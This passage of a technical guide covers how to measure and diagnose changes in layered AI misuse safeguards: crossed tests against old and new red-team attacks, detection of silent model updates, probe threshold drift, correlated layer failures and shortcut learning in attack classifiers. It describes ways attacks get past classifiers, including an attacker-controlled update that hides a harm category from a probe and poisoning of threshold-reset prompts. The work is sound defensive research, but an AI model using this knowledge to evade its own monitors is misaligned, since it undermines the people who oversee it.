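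*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also uses the Shapley value for its main split. The players are the parts of the process that generates the data, and the value of a combination is the change in performance when only the parts in it shift. With *n* parts there are 2^*n* combinations, but the analyst has data for only two of them, all old and all new. The method estimates the rest by reweighting old examples to resemble the new ones. Because it holds the model fixed, it could subdivide the threat's share of the drop but could not attribute any of the drop to the safeguard update.

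The analyst has to know the causal graph, meaning which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts Y from X. Its loss changes by exactly the same amount whether Y causes X and the average of Y shifts, or X causes Y and the average of X shifts, so the performance figures alone can't identify the cause. The method also assumes that the parts can shift independently. Feng and colleagues don't need the graph, but they have to make assumptions about what a shift in a single variable would look like.

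Reweighting also requires the two periods' inputs to overlap, and in red-team data they probably don't. If an attack family grows from 5% to 45% of the suite, each of its 25 attacks in January's suite of 500 has to count nine times. The reweighted suite then carries about as much information as 114 equally weighted attacks. If January's suite contains no attacks from the family, there is nothing to reweight. A crossed test avoids the problem because testers can run the new family directly on the old safeguard. It fails only when the old system can't accept the attack, for example when the attack arrives in an uploaded file and January's assistant didn't take uploads.

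*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in readable subgroups, such as the share of loan applicants who have a job, and reports how much remains unexplained. In one test, a model made up of 100 decision trees predicted a malignancy rate 25.3 percentage points lower for later breast cancer cases than for earlier ones. Explanations based on each tree in turn left between 0.4% and 31.2% of the fall unexplained. In the best explanation, one feature of the cells accounted for most of the fall. The method doesn't require correct labels, so a company could use it to investigate why a classifier flags less live traffic than it used to. But it explains predictions, not errors, so it can't show whether flagging less is a mistake.

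### Attacks that testers kept because they worked

The attack sets in a crossed test are rarely neutral, because testers tend to keep attacks that beat the safeguard version in use at the time.

Suppose testers try 1,000 new attacks on June's safeguard and 100 succeed. January's safeguard would also have let 100 through, but only 60 of them are the same. If the testers compare the safeguards on only the 100 attacks that beat June's, June's stops none and January's stops 40. The update appears to have lowered the share of attacks stopped by 40 percentage points, although each safeguard stops 900 of the original 1,000.

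The testers in the running example can't have filtered this strictly, since June's safeguard stops 80% of their attacks. But if they kept a template whenever it had worked once on the updated system, the update would look worse against June's attacks than it is. That alone could account for the 3-point interaction. Attacks they developed before the update would bias the comparison the other way. No one seems to have published a measurement of this bias in real red-team suites.

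The company can reduce the bias by keeping failed attacks and recording which version of the safeguard each attack was aimed at. It can then compare the two versions separately on the attacks developed against each one. Testers could also build a fresh set of attacks, spending equal time on each version, which would make the comparison cleaner but cost more.

January's attacks may have the opposite problem. If the company added them to the training data for the update, the new classifier may recognise those attacks without being any better at stopping the method behind them. The 91% would then be too high, and the update would have reduced performance by more than 5 points.

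*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose policy is to patch attacks in this way. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.) Every 24 hours, the developer adds known jailbreaks to the training data of its model and classifiers. It doesn't otherwise train on its red team's queries, to avoid overfitting the safeguards to the team's strategies. To test the patching, it edits a successful jailbreak into several variants and gives them to different members of the red team.

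The company could make variants of January's attacks that keep each method but change the wording. Suppose January's safeguard stops 96% of both the originals and the variants, while June's stops 91% of the originals and 85% of the variants. The 11-point drop on the variants is then a better estimate of how much the update weakened the safeguard than the 5-point drop on the originals.

### When the old version is gone

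A company that rents its main model from a supplier may be unable to restore an old version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four language models in September 2025 for bias in investment decisions. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and stopped offering a third through the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. The audit tested fairness, not safeguards, but anyone who has to rerun an old model through a supplier faces the same difficulty.

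If the company saved January's answers, it can still fill three of the four cells by re-scoring those answers and running the current safeguard on both attack sets. In this example, the update lowered the share of January's attacks that were stopped by 5 points, and the remaining 11 points of the drop came from the new attacks or the interaction. The company can't calculate the split in the other order, because that requires knowing how January's safeguard would have done on June's attacks. If it assumes that the update didn't help against June's attacks and that they were no easier to stop than January's, then January's safeguard would have stopped between 80% and 96% of them. The safeguard's Shapley share is then between 2.5 and 10.5 points, which is too wide a range to show whether the safeguard accounts for most of the drop.

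If only the output classifier changed, as in the example, the company can fill the missing cell by running the old classifier on saved drafts of the main model's answers from June. It needs the complete drafts, but the logs may contain only a fragment of an answer if the output classifier stopped it midway.

Running the same inputs on an old model and its replacement is informative, but a difference in results can still have causes other than a change in the safeguards. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, during data collection for *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026). The researchers ran the same voice clips on the old model and its replacement, gpt-audio. Asked whether the speaker was over 13, the old model refused 94.0% of the time and gpt-audio refused on all 924 attempts. Asked an open question about age, gpt-audio either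 refused or requested the clip it had already been sent. The researchers had no evidence that the audio had reached the model, so the higher refusal rate may not mean that gpt-audio was more cautious.

A company that can't keep an old model should record its behaviour while it is in service by regularly running a fixed set of harmful, borderline and harmless prompts. It should record refusals separately from harmful answers, because a replacement can refuse more or less often than the old model. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused by default substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

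### Detecting a silent change

Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and several statistical tests can detect this from the outside. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a method that collects text from the same prompts at different times and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to test whether the same model wrote both samples. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

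*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only one token of output per request. The researchers send the letter "x" and ask for log probabilities, which show how likely each of the model's top choices for that token was. These values vary between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests in each period and measure the distance between the averages. They then shuffle the requests between the periods many times. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

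An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model). Of these changes, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

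Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes returns one of these tokens and sometimes another. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one token appears. If *k* tokens were tied, the chance of missing such a change with *n* reference samples is at most *k*^−*n*. The researchers used 50 samples, which makes this chance negligible.

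False alarms are harder to avoid. With two tied tokens and three new samples, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight changes. One matched a public changelog, which recorded that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

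If the weights are public, the company can compare the supplier's model with its own copy. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response from the supplier and ranks it among many from the copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

None of these tests can establish that a safeguard got worse. A change of hardware can set off an alarm, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. The tests can also miss a change that matters. If a supplier retunes a separate classifier that blocks only harmful prompts, the model's answer to "x" will stay the same. The company should therefore rerun the harmful and borderline reference prompts after an alarm, and also run them on a schedule.

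When a test shows no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. If 200 independent reference prompts all get the same verdict as before, the verdict could still have changed for up to about 1.5% of all such prompts, at 95% confidence.

### What to archive

The UK AI Security Institute proposes evaluating safeguards in five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, documents the evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The safeguards it describes include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. An archive for crossed tests would fit in this category.

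The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues keeps its red team working after release and gives it access to jailbreaks that appear online or for sale. If the estimated risk is heading above the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. This deadline is a placeholder. In a simulation with example parameters, risk crossed the limit three months after a jailbreak completely defeated the safeguards, but a month would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause in days.

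A company working to such a deadline won't have time to reconstruct a six-month-old safeguard from scratch. If it also patches every 24 hours, it will go through about 150 versions between January and June, so it has to be able to restore the version from a particular date. For that, it should save the following:

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every classifier, with its threshold and dates of service | Restoring the old safeguard |
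| The main model, or the version that produced each answer | Restoring the model, or knowing that it changed |
| Standing instructions, randomness, length limits and reasoning setting | Holding conditions fixed |
| Every attack, including failures, with its template, date and target version | Checking for selection bias and related variants |
| Full drafts, final answers and classifier scores | Re-scoring old answers and running old classifiers on new drafts |
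| The judge, its instructions, the definition of harm and the human labels | Scoring all four runs in the same way |
| A list of attacks used in training | Finding old attacks that the company patched individually |
| Repeated answers to the reference prompts | Dating a silent change |

The company may not be able to identify the model version on its own. Facchini argues that providers should identify the version in every response, because users otherwise can't tell when earlier test results no longer apply. The archive will also contain working attacks and harmful answers, so the company should restrict access to it as tightly as access to the unprotected model.

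## Testing each part of the safeguard separately

The crossed test showed that the update made the safeguard worse, by 5 points against January's attacks and 8 points against June's. Those scores are for the whole stack, so to find the part responsible, the company has to follow each attack through the stack and record which layer, if any, stopped it.

### From input handling to enforcement

A layered safeguard has other parts besides its classifiers, and any one part can fail while the others work. Software first assembles the input by joining the conversation together, extracting text from files and cutting anything over a length limit. The classifiers and the main model then process that input, and enforcement code acts on the classifiers' verdicts, for example by stopping an answer midway.

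Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ has a different arrangement. In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and scores every exchange while the model is still writing. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

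final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The final score decides whether the system blocks the exchange. Because the probe only escalates exchanges, many false alarms are acceptable. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Compute cost, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
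|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1% additional compute. That fits the table if the first design added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as Anthropic reported for its original system, because 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%.

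The compute saving is much better established than the gain in robustness. The last row is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in that many queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounties and replaced four of the eight target questions before testing the last two designs.

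An attack can get past the final system if the probe scores the exchange too low to escalate it to the separate classifier, or if the probe escalates it but the final score is still too low. A log that records only "not blocked" doesn't show which of these happened, and lowering the escalation threshold would help only with the first. A fall in the probe's scores causes both failures, because the probe also contributes more than half of the final score. An update to the main model could cause such a fall by changing the activations.

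Enforcement needs its own test, because retraining a classifier won't help if the software doesn't act on its output. During development and red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. They warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if the system around it is misconfigured.

### Recording what each stage did

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) offers a simple format for the log. Each stage of its three-stage pipeline returns a verdict (block, allow or escalate), a confidence score and optional metadata. For diagnosis, the company should also record each stage's input, version and threshold, and whether the system carried out the verdict.

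The model version has to be read from each reply rather than from the company's settings. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule-based filter and several language-model judges that screen the actions of AI agents. For one judge, the provider supplied a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only the version field in the reply showed the substitution.

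The company also has to decide in advance how to count a referral to a human reviewer. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of 560 harmful actions. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.

For the running example, the logs from the four crossed runs look like this:

| Safeguard and attacks | Attacks | Passed by the input classifier | Answered by the model | Missed by the output classifier |
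|---|---|---|---|---|
| January's safeguard, January's attacks | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| June's safeguard, January's attacks | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 (50%) | 45 (45%) |
| January's safeguard, June's attacks | 500 | 250 (50%) | 125 (50%) | 60 (48%) |
| June's safeguard, June's attacks | 500 | 250 (50%) | 125 (50%) | 100 (80%) |

Each percentage is a share of the attacks that reached that stage, so multiplying across a row gives the attack success rate:

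- January's safeguard on January's attacks: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 4%
- June's safeguard on January's attacks: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 9%
- January's safeguard on June's attacks: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.48 = 12%
- June's safeguard on June's attacks: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 20%

The update changed nothing in the first two stages. It raised the output classifier's miss rate from 20% to 45% on January's attacks and from 48% to 80% on June's, so the whole version effect lies there. The company already knew that it had updated only that classifier. The log adds evidence that nothing else changed by accident, such as the main model's standing instructions. (A real log would show small random differences in the other stages too.)

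The new attacks had a broader effect. Against January's safeguard, they raised the input classifier's miss rate by a factor of 1.25 and the output classifier's by a factor of 2.4. Multiplied together, these factors account for the threefold rise from 4% to 12%.

### Why an unchanged stage can miss more

January's output classifier missed 20% of the answers it received in one run and 48% in another, with the same weights and threshold. A change in the mix of answers could explain this. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of plain harmful answers and 60% of disguised ones. If 80 of January's 100 answers are plain and 20 are disguised, it misses 8 + 12 = 20, which is 20%. If 30 of June's 125 answers are plain and 95 are disguised, it misses 3 + 57 = 60, which is 48%.

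A change to an earlier stage can have the same effect without any new attacks. Suppose engineers improve the input classifier so that half of January's plain answers never get written. The output classifier now receives 40 plain answers and 20 disguised ones, and it misses 4 of the plain and 12 of the disguised, or 16 of the 60. Its miss rate rises from 20% to 27%, but successful attacks fall from 20 to 16. An engineer who watched only the miss rate would start repairing the output classifier, even though it works as well as before.

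The company can avoid this mistake by running each stage alone on one fixed set of inputs. It can give the input classifier every stored prompt, give the model the same prompts with both classifiers switched off, and give both versions of the output classifier the same saved answers. Any difference between versions, apart from random variation, must then come from the stage itself.

### Why separate miss rates don't multiply

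Multiplying the miss rates from these separate tests predicts the miss rate of the whole stack only if the stages fail independently, and they often don't.

Suppose that with the classifiers switched off, the model answers 150 of January's 500 attacks, or 30%, and that the input classifier alone misses 200, or 40%. If the two layers failed independently, about 12% of the attacks, or 60, would get past both, but 100 did in the log. The model answered 100 of the 200 attacks that the classifier missed and only 50 of the 300 that the classifier caught, so attacks that beat one layer were more likely to beat the other.

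Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When *ρ* = 0, the formula reduces to the simple product. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.36 and the formula gives 20%, which corresponds to the 100 attacks in the log.

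Yang's results suggest that how correlated the layers' failures are depends on how different the layers are. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When one of the judges was paired with a rule-based filter that missed 13.4% on its own, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang tested a fixed set of actions, so an attacker who studied both layers could get more past them than these figures suggest.

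Cunningham and colleagues found something similar on recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Judging whether two classifiers fail independently requires knowing their error rates as well as how much their errors overlap. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* describes two of its classifiers as failing on disjoint inputs, citing an overlap of only 23% in their errors. But independent errors would overlap that much only if the error rates were around 23% or higher. If the classifiers were more accurate than that, a 23% overlap would mean that they tend to fail together.

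One stage may also score better without improving the whole stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule-based filter's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the added rules caught nothing that three judges and the original filter had let through.

Layers can also change each other's inputs, for example by adding instructions to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Separate tests would have led them to predict that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Attacks also succeeded more often than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell. The company should therefore use separate tests to locate a fault and whole-stack tests to measure protection.

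### Swapping one component at a time

If a release changes several parts, the company can put each new part into January's stack on its own, and each old part into June's. With five changed parts, this takes 12 runs, including the two original stacks, compared with 32 for every combination. If a new part makes the safeguard worse in June's stack but not in January's, it is interacting with another change, and the company can then test pairs of changes.

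Some parts are best tested together. If the developers trained a new probe for a new main model, running that probe on the old model would test a combination that nobody intended to use. But a classifier and its threshold are worth testing separately, because an update can damage either one and each needs a different repair.

### Lost ranking or a moved threshold

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for harmless items and mean 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless items and 95.3% of harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.998.

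Now suppose an update lowers every score by 0.5. Detection drops to 88.0%, so the classifier misses about two and a half times as many attacks. The update doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC is still 0.998. Lowering the threshold by 0.5, to 1.826, restores the original operating point exactly.

If only the harmful scores fall by 0.5, detection also drops to 88.0%, but this time the classifier has become slightly worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones. The AUROC falls to 0.993. Lowering the threshold to 1.826 brings detection back to 95.3%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%.

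Harmless items reveal whether every score has fallen or only the scores of harmful items. Detection falls by the same amount in both cases, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold drops from 1% to 0.24% in the first and stays at 1% in the second. With 1,000 stored harmless items, that is about two flags versus ten, a difference that noise can easily obscure. The average harmless score is more sensitive, because a shift of half a standard deviation is unmistakable in a sample of that size.

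In the running example, the company should score the same harmless answers with both versions of the output classifier and set each version's threshold to flag the same share of them. It can then compare the two versions on January's harmful answers. If June's version misses 20% of them at the matched threshold, as January's version did, only the threshold was wrong. If it still misses 45%, the update damaged the ranking. A figure in between would mean both happened.

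### What model updates do to a fixed threshold

A model update can shift a probe's scores even if nobody changes the probe. Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of those updates on a second dataset. Each probe's threshold flagged about 1% of harmless prompts on the old model.

Of the affected probes, ten became too strict and one became too permissive. The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, after the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version. That probe also detected more harmful prompts (79.1%, up from 39.6%), as did the other nine that became too strict. Such a failure would burden harmless users but could improve a red-team score.

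The one permissive case came when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of failure would lower measured protection, but one case gives little idea of how often it happens.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so an operator who checked only the ranking after an update would have seen nothing wrong. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts a probe as stale if its AUROC started at 0.75 or higher and then either fell by at least 0.05 or ended up below 0.70. None of the 18 probes met these criteria.

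Shire and Kim also compared several checks across 156 combinations of update and model layer. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less:

| Check | What it uses | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Whether harmful prompts still score above harmless ones | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of the scores of stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
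| Direct count | Number of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Any change in the distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught the most damage but also raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless updates. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates performance from unlabelled scores, had fewer false alarms than the estimated rate but caught only 47.9% of the damage. Comparing the old and new models' activations didn't help much either. In one update, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

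The estimated rate works because the mean and spread of the harmless scores capture most of what an update does to them. In the second group of updates, a model based on those two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 cases. A model that allowed only for a shift in the mean did so in 73.0%, so the uniform shift in the earlier calculation is a simplification. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved appreciably, the two-number model's success rate fell to 77.3%.

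The AUROC rule is still worth applying, because updates sometimes damage the ranking. Duan found that fine-tuning often made probes stale, while storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly left them intact. The signal usually survived in the model, but the probe's direction no longer matched it. According to Shire and Kim, Duan recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC by retraining probes on the new activations, which resetting a threshold would not have done.

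It is hard to say which kinds of update are most dangerous. In Shire and Kim's first group, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one, eight of nine probes became too strict. Two of nine did in the second group, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, and they chose the first group's updates without a fixed rule. In a separate experiment on one Mistral model, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as fine-tuning on general data did. Each result in that experiment comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that an operator shouldn't skip the check just because a supplier describes an update as a safety improvement.

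### Resetting the threshold

The reset that brought Shire and Kim's first nine probes back to their target rate took only 1,000 stored harmless prompts, scored with the updated model. The average false-positive rate was within 2% of its target each time.

Resetting the threshold fixes only the false-positive rate. In the worst case, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, the figures for the same update were 71.3% and 62.6%. Detection in the other comparisons stayed close to its old level or rose. An operator who resets a threshold should therefore measure detection again on labelled harmful prompts.

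Thresholds still need checking when the target is looser. When they were set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, five of the 18 probes still became too strict, and the same probe as before became too permissive.

The stored prompts must come from the same population the operator used to set the original threshold, and attackers should not be able to add to them. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very highly, the reset probe detected between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. Those ten made up the full 1% of stored prompts allowed to score above the threshold, so the reset moved the threshold above every harmless score.

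Using unlabelled live traffic instead of stored prompts has a similar weakness. One method sets the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic before and after the update. If the harmful share of traffic rises from 1% to 5% in the meantime, the method raises the threshold to compensate, which would weaken the safeguard as attacks become more common. In tests of this case on the main dataset, detection dropped to between 20% and 23%.

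Harmless prompts also can't reveal damage to a single category of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated rate. A further check using labelled harmful prompts from each category caught the attack in all three of those runs. The researchers designed this check after seeing the attack, and they didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it. Keeping some secret harmful prompts for every category is still a sensible precaution.

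### When the inputs move the scores

A threshold can become wrong even without an update. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a secret trigger. The detector works on systems that speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model's output departs from the small one's predictions, and the acceptance rate usually drops. The detector raises an alarm when the rate is abnormal.

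The normal rate depends on the task. On harmless requests, it averaged about 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries of news articles. An operator who set the threshold on mathematics would get too many false alarms on summaries, though neither model had changed. Within each kind of task, the detector could still distinguish triggered requests from clean ones, with an AUROC between 0.965 and 1.000 for chat, mathematics and code, but only 0.874 for summaries. SpecGuard doesn't look for misuse, but any classifier whose scores on harmless requests vary by topic or format could have the same problem.

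The moved thresholds reported by Shire and Kim and by Wen and colleagues look alike in live traffic, because the share of harmless requests flagged changes in both. The company can tell them apart by rescoring its stored harmless prompts. If the stored prompts' scores have changed, something in the system has changed. If they score as before but recent harmless requests score differently, the inputs have changed, and resetting the threshold on the stored prompts would leave it where it was. The company would instead need to reset it on a new sample of recent harmless traffic, with people checking the highest-scoring items so that a few hidden attacks don't determine the threshold.

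## Finding weaknesses a classifier learned from its training data

The company's input classifier did not change between January and June, but it missed 40% of attacks in January and 50% in June. June's attackers may have used methods that nobody could have expected the classifier to catch. Or the classifier may have learned a poor rule from its training data, and that rule happened to work better on January's attacks than on June's.

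### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognize harmful requests, using 10,000 attacks from a jailbreak forum and 10,000 harmless business emails. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the text looks like an email, which is much easier to learn than what makes a request harmful. A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes an input harmful.

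The usual test won't expose the problem. The developer sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing, but that fifth also consists of forum posts and emails, so the shortcut still works and the classifier gets a near-perfect score.

Suppose the company lets its assistant read users' mail, and the classifier passes a harmful request inside an email. This is a latent weakness, because the classifier would have caught the same request in a forum post. It looks like a threat shift because the classifier hasn't changed and the inputs come from a new source, but the attacker may not have invented anything.

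### Leaving out one source at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much the usual test overstates performance. The study combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. For the main test, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text and six contain both. In the Mosscap dataset, every prompt is an attempt to extract a password and comes with the same standing instructions, so a classifier could label the whole dataset correctly by recognising those instructions.

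Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The usual test was five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every source then appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
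2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was removed.
4. Put it back, remove the next one, and repeat until every dataset has had a turn.
5. Pool the scores, calculate the AUROC, and compare it with the cross-validation result.

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. This means a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time with datasets left out. Probes on the other three models reached at least 0.998 in cross-validation. With datasets left out, the AUROC fell to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B and to 0.845 and 0.829 for two Qwen-3.5 models.

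Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each source:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
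| Enron | Harmless business email only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the smallest gaps mean little. The Enron result is the most useful for diagnosis. The probe flagged 0.8% of these harmless messages when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A new attack method can't explain the increase, because the dataset contains no attacks.

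Classifiers also differ in how well they detect unfamiliar attacks. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

The pooled AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so part of the gap may come from thresholds shifting between datasets. But the probes also lost some ability to rank prompts within a dataset. Among the datasets with both attacks and harmless text, the AUROC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables.

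Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack. Without Mosscap, the training data contain hardly any password-extraction attacks, so the probe might do worse on Mosscap even if it had never used a shortcut.

### Which features depend on one source

Fomin next trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The attack probes could therefore have used this shortcut, but the result doesn't show that they did.

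To look for features that depend on a single source, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or a request about explosives. A linear probe gives each feature a weight, and Fomin's retention score measures how well that weight survives when a dataset is missing:

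*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ).

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. The score is the lowest ratio over all the datasets. With three datasets, two invented features might look like this:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to drop its rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
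| Has an email header | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

The negative weight means an email header lowers the attack score. The weight nearly vanishes when dataset C is left out of training, so the probe learned from C to treat email as harmless.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it would be 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't always mean that a feature is a shortcut. A feature that correctly detects password extraction would lose most of its weight if Mosscap were left out of training, because almost no other dataset has examples to learn it from.

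In the most important check, Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama features, and the mean AUROC over the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. If the shortcuts had caused the gap, removing them should have improved the score on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Attempts to fix the problem during training did little better. Seven standard repairs, including giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy the most. Deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points, so some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to detect attacks.

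Leave-one-dataset-out testing is also limited, as Fomin notes, to a fixed collection of existing attacks. It can't show how a classifier would hold up against someone who studies it and keeps adjusting an attack until it gets through. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and it may only mean that the datasets resemble one another.

### Changing one thing at a time

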